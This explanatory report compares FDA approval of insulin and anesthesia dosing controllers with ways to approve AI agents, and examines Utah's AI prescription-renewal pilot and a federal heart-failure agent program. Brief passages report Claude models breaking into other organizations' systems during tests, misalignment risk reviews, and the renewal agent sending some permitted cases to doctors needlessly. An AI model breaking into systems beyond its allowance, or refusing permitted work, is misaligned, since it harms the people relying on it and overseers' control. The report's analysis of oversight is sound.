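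## Who approves a dosing system, and could anyone approve an agent?

In the United States, the FDA must review an insulin controller before a company may sell it. The agency's permission covers one product for its intended use, meaning the stated purpose, population and setting that it reviewed. Permission for a controller to dose adults at home does not cover dosing toddlers or use in an intensive care unit.

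### What the FDA decides

The legal standard is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. A device can therefore meet this standard even though it will harm someone. For example, a pump's infusion set sometimes blocks, which can lead to ketoacidosis, but the FDA approves pumps because most patients are better off with them.

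The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices lists four kinds of application. The device's risk determines which one a manufacturer needs.

- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness with its own evidence. The MiniMed 670G went this way.
- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants it, the agency also creates a class with written requirements for later devices of that kind.
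- In a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.
- A humanitarian device exemption is for rare conditions, where a full trial of effectiveness may be impossible.

The agency's guidance makes no specific recommendations about controllers that use machine learning. The agency asks manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan with it.

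Much of the review depends on the intended use. For the 670G, Medtronic used it to decide whom to recruit (people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over), what to measure and which failures to look for. The intended use also determines which other treatments FDA reviewers consider when they weigh the device's benefits and risks for those patients.

### What patients were doing before

The main alternative to an insulin controller was the patient, who was often busy or asleep. People with type 1 diabetes already had full authority over a drug that can kill them, without a license or anyone checking each dose, and most missed the usual glucose targets. Around 2010, US emergency departments treated nearly 100,000 cases of insulin-related low blood sugar and dosing errors a year.

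The usual five conditions describe only the machine and its trials. A sixth would be that existing practice is poor enough for an imperfect machine to improve on it.

Some patients built their own closed loops without waiting for approval. Tidepool, a nonprofit, took one of these systems to the FDA, which cleared a version of it in January 2023. The evidence included a study of people already using the homemade version. By then, refusing to clear any such system would not have stopped patients from using one.

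Poor existing practice also makes the evidence cheaper. Suppose a trial has to show that a device cuts the rate of some serious event from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$. With the usual conventions (a 5 percent chance of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}$$

patient-years, or operations if the rate is per operation. Before the Control-IQ trial, its participants had severe hypoglycemia at a rate of about 4 per 100 patient-years. To show that a device halves that rate, investigators would need about 1,200 patient-years in each group. Anesthesia kills roughly one patient in 100,000, so to show that a machine halves that rate, they would need 4.7 million operations in each group. Neither kind of trial usually tries this, and both rely on more common measures. But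 the Control-IQ investigators found a large gain in time in range with only 168 people because there was so much room for improvement.

Companies deciding whether to delegate work to an agent differ just as much in what the agent would replace. A clinic with no interpreter gains a lot from an agent that translates appointment letters with a few mistakes, while a company with a careful payroll clerk gains much less from an agent with the same error rate. They also need to know how often the existing work goes wrong. Diabetes clinics had years of HbA1c results to compare with, but most companies probably have no record of how often their staff refund the wrong amount.

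### What other dosing machines show about the conditions

Hybrid insulin systems met all five conditions, and the alternative to them was poor, so we can't tell from their success which of these factors mattered. Other machines met only some of the conditions, or met all of them but competed with a better alternative.

A fully closed loop uses the same drug, pump and dose limits as a hybrid one, yet Lal and colleagues found none with clearance in January 2026. The weak point is relying on feedback at meals. New systems also now compete with hybrid loops, not just with patients who calculate their own doses. MiniMed Vivera did worse without meal announcements, but those results might still look excellent compared with dosing by hand.

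Anesthesia offers a closer test because two kinds of closed loop automate work that the same anesthesiologist would otherwise do by hand. One kind, end-tidal control, adjusts the gas supply to hold the anesthetic in the patient's exhaled breath at a concentration the anesthesiologist chooses. The FDA approved GE HealthCare's version in 2022, more than a decade after hospitals in Europe began using it. The other kind adjusts an anesthetic to hold an index of brain activity, computed from an electroencephalogram (EEG), within a set band. In trials, these systems have generally kept the index in its band for more of the time than anesthesiologists did by hand, but as of 2025 none had US approval.

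The difference in approval probably comes from what the sensor measures. A gas concentration is a physical quantity, and the anesthesiologist still decides how much each patient needs. The EEG index is an easily distorted estimate of unconsciousness, so a controller that relies on it also takes over part of that decision. Both kinds of controller compete with an anesthesiologist who is already in the room, so that competition can't explain why only one kind is approved.

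Sedasys, from Johnson & Johnson, met the conditions but still failed. It gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to people having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. It tracked their oxygen, breathing and heart, and checked whether they were awake by prompting them to squeeze a vibrating handset. If a patient seemed too deeply sedated, it reduced or stopped the drug by itself. Only the medical team could raise the dose, so Sedasys had similar authority to the early insulin systems that could suspend a pump but not speed it up.

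In a randomized trial of 1,000 patients, the Sedasys group had about a quarter of the oxygen shortfall, measured by depth and duration, of patients given the usual sedatives. An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favor of the device in 2009, but the agency rejected it in 2010, partly because of concerns about who would give a drug normally reserved for people trained in general anesthesia. After the company appealed, the FDA approved the device in May 2013 for healthier adults only, with an anesthesia professional immediately available.

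Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016, after poor sales. Anesthesiologists had opposed it, many doctors wanted deeper sedation than it could give, and the requirement to have a specialist nearby reduced the savings. The machine had to compete with a skilled person who was already there and whom insurers often paid separately.

| System | Weakest of the five conditions | Alternative | Outcome in the US |
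|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid insulin loop | Feedback at meals, which the user compensates for | The patient dosing by hand | Approved in 2016, now widely used |
| Fully closed insulin loop | Feedback at meals | A hybrid loop | None cleared as of January 2026 |
| Gas anesthesia loop | None obvious | An anesthesiologist | Approved in 2022 |
| EEG-guided anesthesia | Feedback, because the index can mislead | An anesthesiologist | None approved as of 2025 |
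| Sedasys | None obvious | A doctor or nurse giving sedatives, or an anesthesiologist | Approved in 2013, withdrawn from sale in 2016 |

In these five cases, the conditions predict approval fairly well, and the alternative better explains whether people kept using the machine. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, particularly since companies choose what to submit, but they are evidence against the idea that a bad status quo was the only reason for delegating insulin dosing. The FDA approved two machines that competed with trained professionals, and both left the professional in charge of the main decision.

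### Control after approval

After approval, a manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must report it to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to protect other patients. It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA can also require follow-up studies, as it did for the 670G.

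These reports matter because some faults appear only when many people use a device for years. In the 670G's pump, a small ring held the insulin cartridge in place. If the ring broke, the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. By early 2020, Medtronic had received 26,421 complaints about this fault in the 670G and a related pump, with 2,175 injuries and one death. A software cap on insulin on board can't protect against this fault, because the software counts the insulin it ordered rather than the insulin the pump delivered.

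AI developers have much looser duties. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives the largest developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but it defines those incidents in terms of catastrophic harm and loss of control. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took 81 days to report to the police, would probably not qualify.

Software changes also need control, even when they seem minor. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the phone app that works with its t:slim X2 pump. That version didn't change the dosing algorithm, but it could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant communication drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The company had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

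A manufacturer normally needs new FDA permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers get a plan for such changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and why the device will still be safe. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an algorithm on new glucose data and release the new version only if it doesn't cause more episodes of low blood sugar in simulations. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

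The FDA has also made the parts of an insulin system interchangeable. Between 2018 and 2019, it created separate classes for sensors, pumps and controllers that work with other companies' products. Sensors must meet numerical limits. For instance, the manufacturer must show with 95 percent confidence that, when true glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70 percent of readings fall within 15 percent of the laboratory value. A sensor must also never read below 70 when true glucose is above 180. Control-IQ was the first device in the controller class. The rules for that class require clinical data, a record of critical events, safe behavior when a connection drops, and an agreement with the makers of connected devices about who investigates complaints.

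Replacing an agent's language model is more like replacing a dosing system's controller than replacing its sensor. A sensor is interchangeable because a few numbers describe everything the controller needs from it. The controller is the only part for which the FDA asks for evidence of patient outcomes.

Developers replace models often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 by November. The FDA aims to decide on a De Novo request within 150 days of review, so a company that applied in June with an agent built on Fable 5 might not get a decision until two newer versions were out.

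A plan approved in advance could help with modest claims about an agent's reliability. Suppose the plan for a refund agent allows a new model once it has handled 3,000 real requests in parallel with staff without a serious error. By the rule of three, that result would exclude serious error rates above 1 in 1,000 with about 95% confidence. A store with 1,000 requests a day could finish the test in three days. If the plan set the limit at one disaster in a million requests, the same store would need more than eight years, unless it relied on simulated customers.

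### Proposals for approving agents

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue autonomy certificates to developers, based on the five user roles from operator to observer. Other developers and agents could read an agent's certificate before connecting to it. A company assembling a system from several agents would know which ones rely on a person to step in. Feng and colleagues also want tests in which a user works alongside the agent, since ordinary benchmarks only measure how well the agent performs alone.

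The main weakness of a certificate based on user roles is that it leaves out agency, so an agent with a calculator and an agent with a shell could hold the same one. Users can also change their role, as many of Claude Code's users did by turning off permission checks. A certifier would therefore have to review the settings users can choose, as the FDA does, as well as the default.

Other proposals take the FDA itself as the model. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for work on the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a requirement to run certain experiments, combined with a government license that depends on the results. They find several reasons why it would fit the most advanced AI models badly:

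- The product is hard to define. A model changes when someone retrains it or gives it new tools.
- Nobody can list all the possible harms or estimate their probabilities. For insulin, the main ones have been known for a century.
- The risks can spread beyond the user, whereas an insulin overdose mainly harms the wearer.
- One company may train the model, another add the tools and a third put it to work, so it is unclear who should apply.

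Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They expect that lighter forms of regulation and better tests could ease some of these problems. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was more favorable to approval in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), though it warned against copying the FDA wholesale. It stressed that the FDA's power comes from controlling entry to the market. Companies run expensive trials because they can't sell without them, and the trials produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

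Approval also has drawbacks when it works as intended. American anesthesiologists waited more than ten years for a gas controller that their European colleagues already had. AI models go out of date in months, so a similar delay would amount to a ban.

Standards are a lighter alternative. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on AI agents that includes security and how an agent proves its identity and permissions. A future regulator could test agents against such standards, much as the FDA relies on an international standard for closed-loop controllers. But the standards are voluntary by themselves, and meeting requirements for security and identity would not establish that an agent does its job well.

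### Licensing without a published standard

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, floated vetting new AI models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to an article in Just Security. The executive order that President Trump signed in June ruled out mandatory licensing. But Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has since built a licensing system in practice.

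| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The order calls for a voluntary framework and disclaims any licensing requirement |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removes them from public access |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the government's request |
| July 1 | Anthropic's models return |
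| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has given OpenAI the green light for a broad release |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the framework and decline to publish it |

The framework gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who may see it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. It also reports that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models.

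Conner criticizes the administration but accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Conner objects to doing so in secret and without Congress, and proposes remedies that include mandatory disclosure and court review. Another Just Security article argues that a mandatory scheme would need authority from an existing or new law, and that the June order cites none. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any license for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, should come with free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

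AI companies lack the kind of review process that Johnson & Johnson had for Sedasys. Johnson & Johnson knew the standard the device had to meet, and when the FDA refused approval, the company appealed and won. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence when it approves such a device. An AI company can't check its model against a framework that outsiders can't read, and nobody else can tell whether the government treated two companies alike.

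The review also has a different purpose. Officials are mainly concerned that a model could help hackers, so they look at what the model can do and who may have it. The review doesn't determine whether an agent built on a model already on sale may issue refunds or change medical records without asking.

### Who checks what developers claim

Companies also assess their own models, and some invite outsiders to review the result. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR then reviewed that part of the report.

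Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An insulin pump manufacturer making the same argument would ask the FDA to approve a controller because the pump was too small to hold a fatal dose. That can be a good argument, but it would no longer apply if the company built a bigger pump.

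The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. METR got far more access for a second project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

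Readers could see less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The FDA also keeps trade secrets confidential, but it can demand more data and refuse permission, while METR can only publish its opinion.

More access might not be enough, because reviewers also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Insulin trials used agreed measures, but an auditor of AI risk often has to invent a measure and apply it in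 the same report.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that companies compare their models by how well they predict text, and use the result in shared safety standards. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

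and its perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1.

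Under the proposal, companies would agree not to train models past a given loss until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed limits of this kind in an essay on November 30, but they did not name an outside body to verify the limits.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own figures, offered to collaborate, and raised objections. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company isn't equivalent to 0.76 at another. Loss also reflects only the first stage of training, not what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone would probably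 lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

In the FDA's terms, loss is the feedback variable and dangerous capability is the controlled variable, and dangerous capability can rise a lot while loss stays the same. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of evaluators who work inside the companies, which would help with false reporting but wouldn't make loss a better measure of dangerous capability.

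A capability limit, even a perfect one, would give people time to learn how to supervise stronger models. Unlike device approval, it wouldn't establish what a hospital or a store should let an agent do, and a model far below the limit can still wipe a database.

### Whether an agent can have an intended use

The most basic objection to approving AI agents is that a general-purpose model has no intended use. Reviewers can weigh a controller's benefits against its risks because they know who will wear it and what it will do. A model that writes poems, fixes software and negotiates with suppliers has more tasks than its developer can list, and there is no single group of users to test it on or alternative to compare it with.

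One reply is that a regulator could approve each deployment instead of the model. Some insulin controllers already run on ordinary phones, which don't need FDA approval themselves. The manufacturer of an interchangeable controller must specify which devices may run it and ensure that they meet the specification. A regulator could similarly review a refund agent as a product, including its model, instructions, tools and caps, and approve it for refunds up to a stated amount.

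The comparison with phones is only partly convincing. A phone runs the controller's calculation as written, while a language model supplies the judgment, so a regulator would need to test the whole agent again when the model changes. There would also be too many agents to review one by one. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through its 510(k) route, and a single software company could set up that many agents in a day. A regulator could instead define classes with written requirements for each, as the FDA did for glucose controllers. Agents that issue small refunds might form one class, with a cap on unchecked payments and a duty to report errors. Only a new kind of agent, or one with unusually dangerous powers, would need a full review.

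Some harms happen before deployment, as when Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Thieves could also use stolen model weights without the approved limits. Approving deployments can't address these risks, so someone would still have to oversee the models themselves.

The remaining case is an agent that a company sells for "any task on a computer". Reviewers would have nothing definite to test, and by the FDA's standard they would have to refuse approval for that use. They could still let the agent act freely where it can undo its actions and require it to ask before taking any others. The company could then apply for more authority one use at a time, with evidence for each. Insulin systems gained their authority step by step in much the same way. A federal program developing agents for heart-failure care has also chosen a single medical use, for which it intends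 to seek FDA authorization.

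## What happened when language-model agents were given medical authority?

In January 2026, Utah began to let an AI agent take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first of its kind in the country to be approved by a state. The agent belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. A more ambitious federal program, ADVOCATE, aims for agents that can adjust the drugs of people with heart failure. Both programs copy parts of the arrangement for insulin, so they test whether the five conditions also work for language models.

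### What Utah's agent may do

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah promised not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against Doctronic over these renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms, but patients can still sue.

The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of 192. Most are common long-term medicines, such as blood-pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. The agent can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Injectable drugs are excluded, so it can't renew insulin, but it can renew glipizide, a diabetes pill that, like insulin, can cause low blood sugar.

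A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
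4. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

For each request, the agent has about as few choices as an insulin controller. It can grant a renewal for one of three periods or decline it. The hard part is getting the information it needs to choose, nearly all of which comes from a conversation.

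The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the agent has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the agent passed on |

Press accounts of these phases differ. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the system needed no doctor, which was wrong for phase 1. According to a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), a state spokesperson said that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so the total would be 2,250 prescriptions. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, but it lets the state amend the plan in writing. A higher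 threshold would help explain why phase 1 has lasted so long.

Even a perfect record in these phases would leave a lot of uncertainty. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above 1.2 percent, and 1,250 would rule out rates above about 1 in 400. Those patients are also spread over 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug in phase 1. Some drugs may reach phase 3 before a doctor has reviewed any renewals of them.

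Phase 3 would catch few rare errors. If the agent issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random sample of 5 percent would have only a 40 percent chance of including any of the dangerous ones. The agreement lists measures for doctors and the company to track, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no passing score for any of them.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

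| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| **The agent recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but the second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| **The agent passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agreed that it needed one | 193 |
| The doctor found the agent overcautious | 87 |

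The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase 1 was supposed to end at 250 patients, so the results probably cover hundreds of requests. If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and chance could easily move the 91 percent figure by four points in either direction.

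Counting the second opinions raises agreement from 91 to 97 percent, but this adjustment can only raise the figure. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first had objected, and the published results mention no second review of the cases where the first had agreed. If a second doctor had questioned 9 percent of those, another 59 renewals per 1,000 requests would have been disputed.

Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with each other. Doctors disagree with one another, so this is a fair standard for routine judgment calls. It works less well for rare dangerous cases, because an agent could match the doctors' overall rate and still miss most of the patients who have started to bleed internally.

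The reviewers also judged each case on the information the agent had collected. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might have black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. If the agent doesn't ask about this and she doesn't mention it, the doctor sees a normal history and approves the renewal, which counts as agreement in the results. To find such an error, someone would have to question the patient again or follow her health afterward.

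Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had earlier cited a higher figure, a match with human doctors in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure seems to come from a study in Doctronic's proposal. The study, co-written by the company's two founders, covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits rather than prescription renewals. It found that treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent of the visits and the leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent.

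The agent's caution is reassuring for now. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and reports that the state isn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the agent can't identify in advance which of its 280 referrals a doctor would consider unnecessary. If the company makes it approve more of the 87 unnecessary ones, it will probably also approve some of the 193 that needed a doctor.

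Little is known about whether patients are better off. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between the agent and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The agreement also does not provide for a comparison group, a weakness it shares with the 670G's pivotal trial.

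### Why doctors objected

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the program's immediate suspension in a letter on April 20, 2026, though an Associated Press story dates the letter to March. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision. A doctor may use it to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug has stopped working.

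The board's chair, Alan Smith, said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

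The state's reply answers the concern about phase 1, but the doctors worried mostly about what comes after it. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote that agreement rates alone don't show that the agent is safe to use independently. It opposes automatic renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses clinically significant problems. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

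In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded much of the medical argument. It explains that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, while a full health record may also show her kidney function, her blood pressure and whether a hospital has stopped a drug. The memo adds that the information missing from pharmacy records matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

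The office defended the pilot by comparing it with how renewals work now. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine can be harmed. Insulin controllers also replaced a poor alternative, but nobody knows exactly how poor the current renewal process is because, according to the memo, national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited.

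The office decided to encourage access to full health records without requiring it. On a first or second visit, Doctronic should ask the patient to share her records or to take a free telehealth appointment. She can decline both, and the company then records why.

For the riskier drugs, the office proposed stricter rules:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- Before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots, the agent should ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke, interacting medicines and planned surgery. Any "yes" goes to a doctor. The first refill lasts only 30 days, and the patient sees a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current lab results on file.
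- Patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90.

These rules add some of the feedback that a renewal lacks, but doctors and laboratories have to supply it. They also show how hard it is to choose a safe list of drugs in advance. The memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, then proposes lab tests for several drugs on it.

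Accounts of the list differ slightly but can be reconciled. The state's reviewers had several drugs removed before launch, leaving the 192 in the agreement. The later slides mention one more removal, presumably of flecainide, which would be consistent with Fierce Healthcare's count of 191.

### Who is responsible, and where the pilot stands

Doctronic's terms of service claimed that the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of \$200 or six months of fees. The state's memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, on the grounds that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had also found the contract unclear about who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she warned of scope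 creep, in which a company makes large changes to a system after close scrutiny ends.

The FDA's role is unsettled. Doctronic's executives regard the agent as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think it is a medical device, in which case it would have to meet the FDA's standard of safety and effectiveness. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. The executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for any, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

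In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. However, the pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after its launch, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor the state has confirmed a later phase. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots on October 9. The pilot's original twelve-month term ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. All the published results therefore come from a period when a doctor approved every renewal, so they can't show how the agent performs without that approval.

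In October, Utah went beyond renewals and approved three more pilots, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne agent will also go through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new agents could eventually provide treatment without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators at the start (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

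The renewal results provide little evidence about whether an agent can start a treatment. Everyone in the first pilot already had a diagnosis and a drug that a clinician had chosen, and most had presumably taken it for a while without serious trouble. A first prescription has no such history. Developers of insulin systems tested each new kind of decision separately.

### Agents that may change the dose

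ADVOCATE is a program of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research. The program's agents may adjust a patient's medication, which Utah's renewal agent may not. A second AI supervises them. Trials run alongside normal care, and developers must submit their agents to the FDA within 24 months of receiving an award. The program therefore specified from the start that the FDA would review the agents, while Utah left open who would review its agent.

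Treating heart failure suits an agent better than renewing prescriptions does, because some of the feedback is quick. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. A diuretic such as furosemide makes the kidneys remove the fluid, and a bathroom scale shows the result within a day or so. An agent that adjusts the diuretic using daily weights would work like an insulin controller, but more slowly.

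Other heart-failure drugs are harder to adjust this way. Spironolactone can raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart, often without warning symptoms. A patient's weight could stay at her target of 180 pounds while her potassium climbs to a dangerous level, and only a blood test would reveal it. With beta-blockers, early feedback can be misleading. They help many patients live longer, but some feel worse in the first weeks, so an agent that relied on how patients felt might stop a drug that was helping them.

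A supervisory AI is useful only for errors that it can recognize. Suppose the agent makes ten harmful changes in every 10,000, and the supervisor catches 90 percent of them, so one gets through. If half of the harmful changes happen because nobody has measured the patient's potassium, the supervisor has no potassium result either and misses all five. It still catches 90 percent of the other five, so on average 5.5 get through. For the patients with no potassium result, a blood test would help more than a better supervisor.

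Parallel trials protect patients while investigators compare the agent's choices with clinicians'. But as with the refund agent, these trials can't show how patients would have fared under choices that nobody carried out. At some point the agent has to treat patients itself, preferably in a randomized trial.

The company Updoc designed its medical agent to separate conversation from clinical authority. A language model talks to the patient but can't change her treatment by itself. A rule system checks each action the model proposes and decides whether to allow it.

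For instance, a patient might report swollen ankles and a gain of four pounds in three days, and the model might propose raising her furosemide from 40 to 80 milligrams. The rules could require that her clinician has authorized changes to this drug, that 80 milligrams is within the permitted range, and that she has had normal potassium and kidney results in the past two weeks. If any condition isn't met, the proposal goes to a clinician.

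Updoc's separation works like the safety layer of an insulin controller and is a form of least privilege. It works well when the facts come from a laboratory or a scale. But some facts, such as whether the patient feels dizzy when she stands up, can only come from the conversation. If the model misinterprets her answer, the rules will approve a harmful dose even though they are applied correctly. The separation therefore protects better against a model that exceeds its authority than against one that misinterprets the patient.

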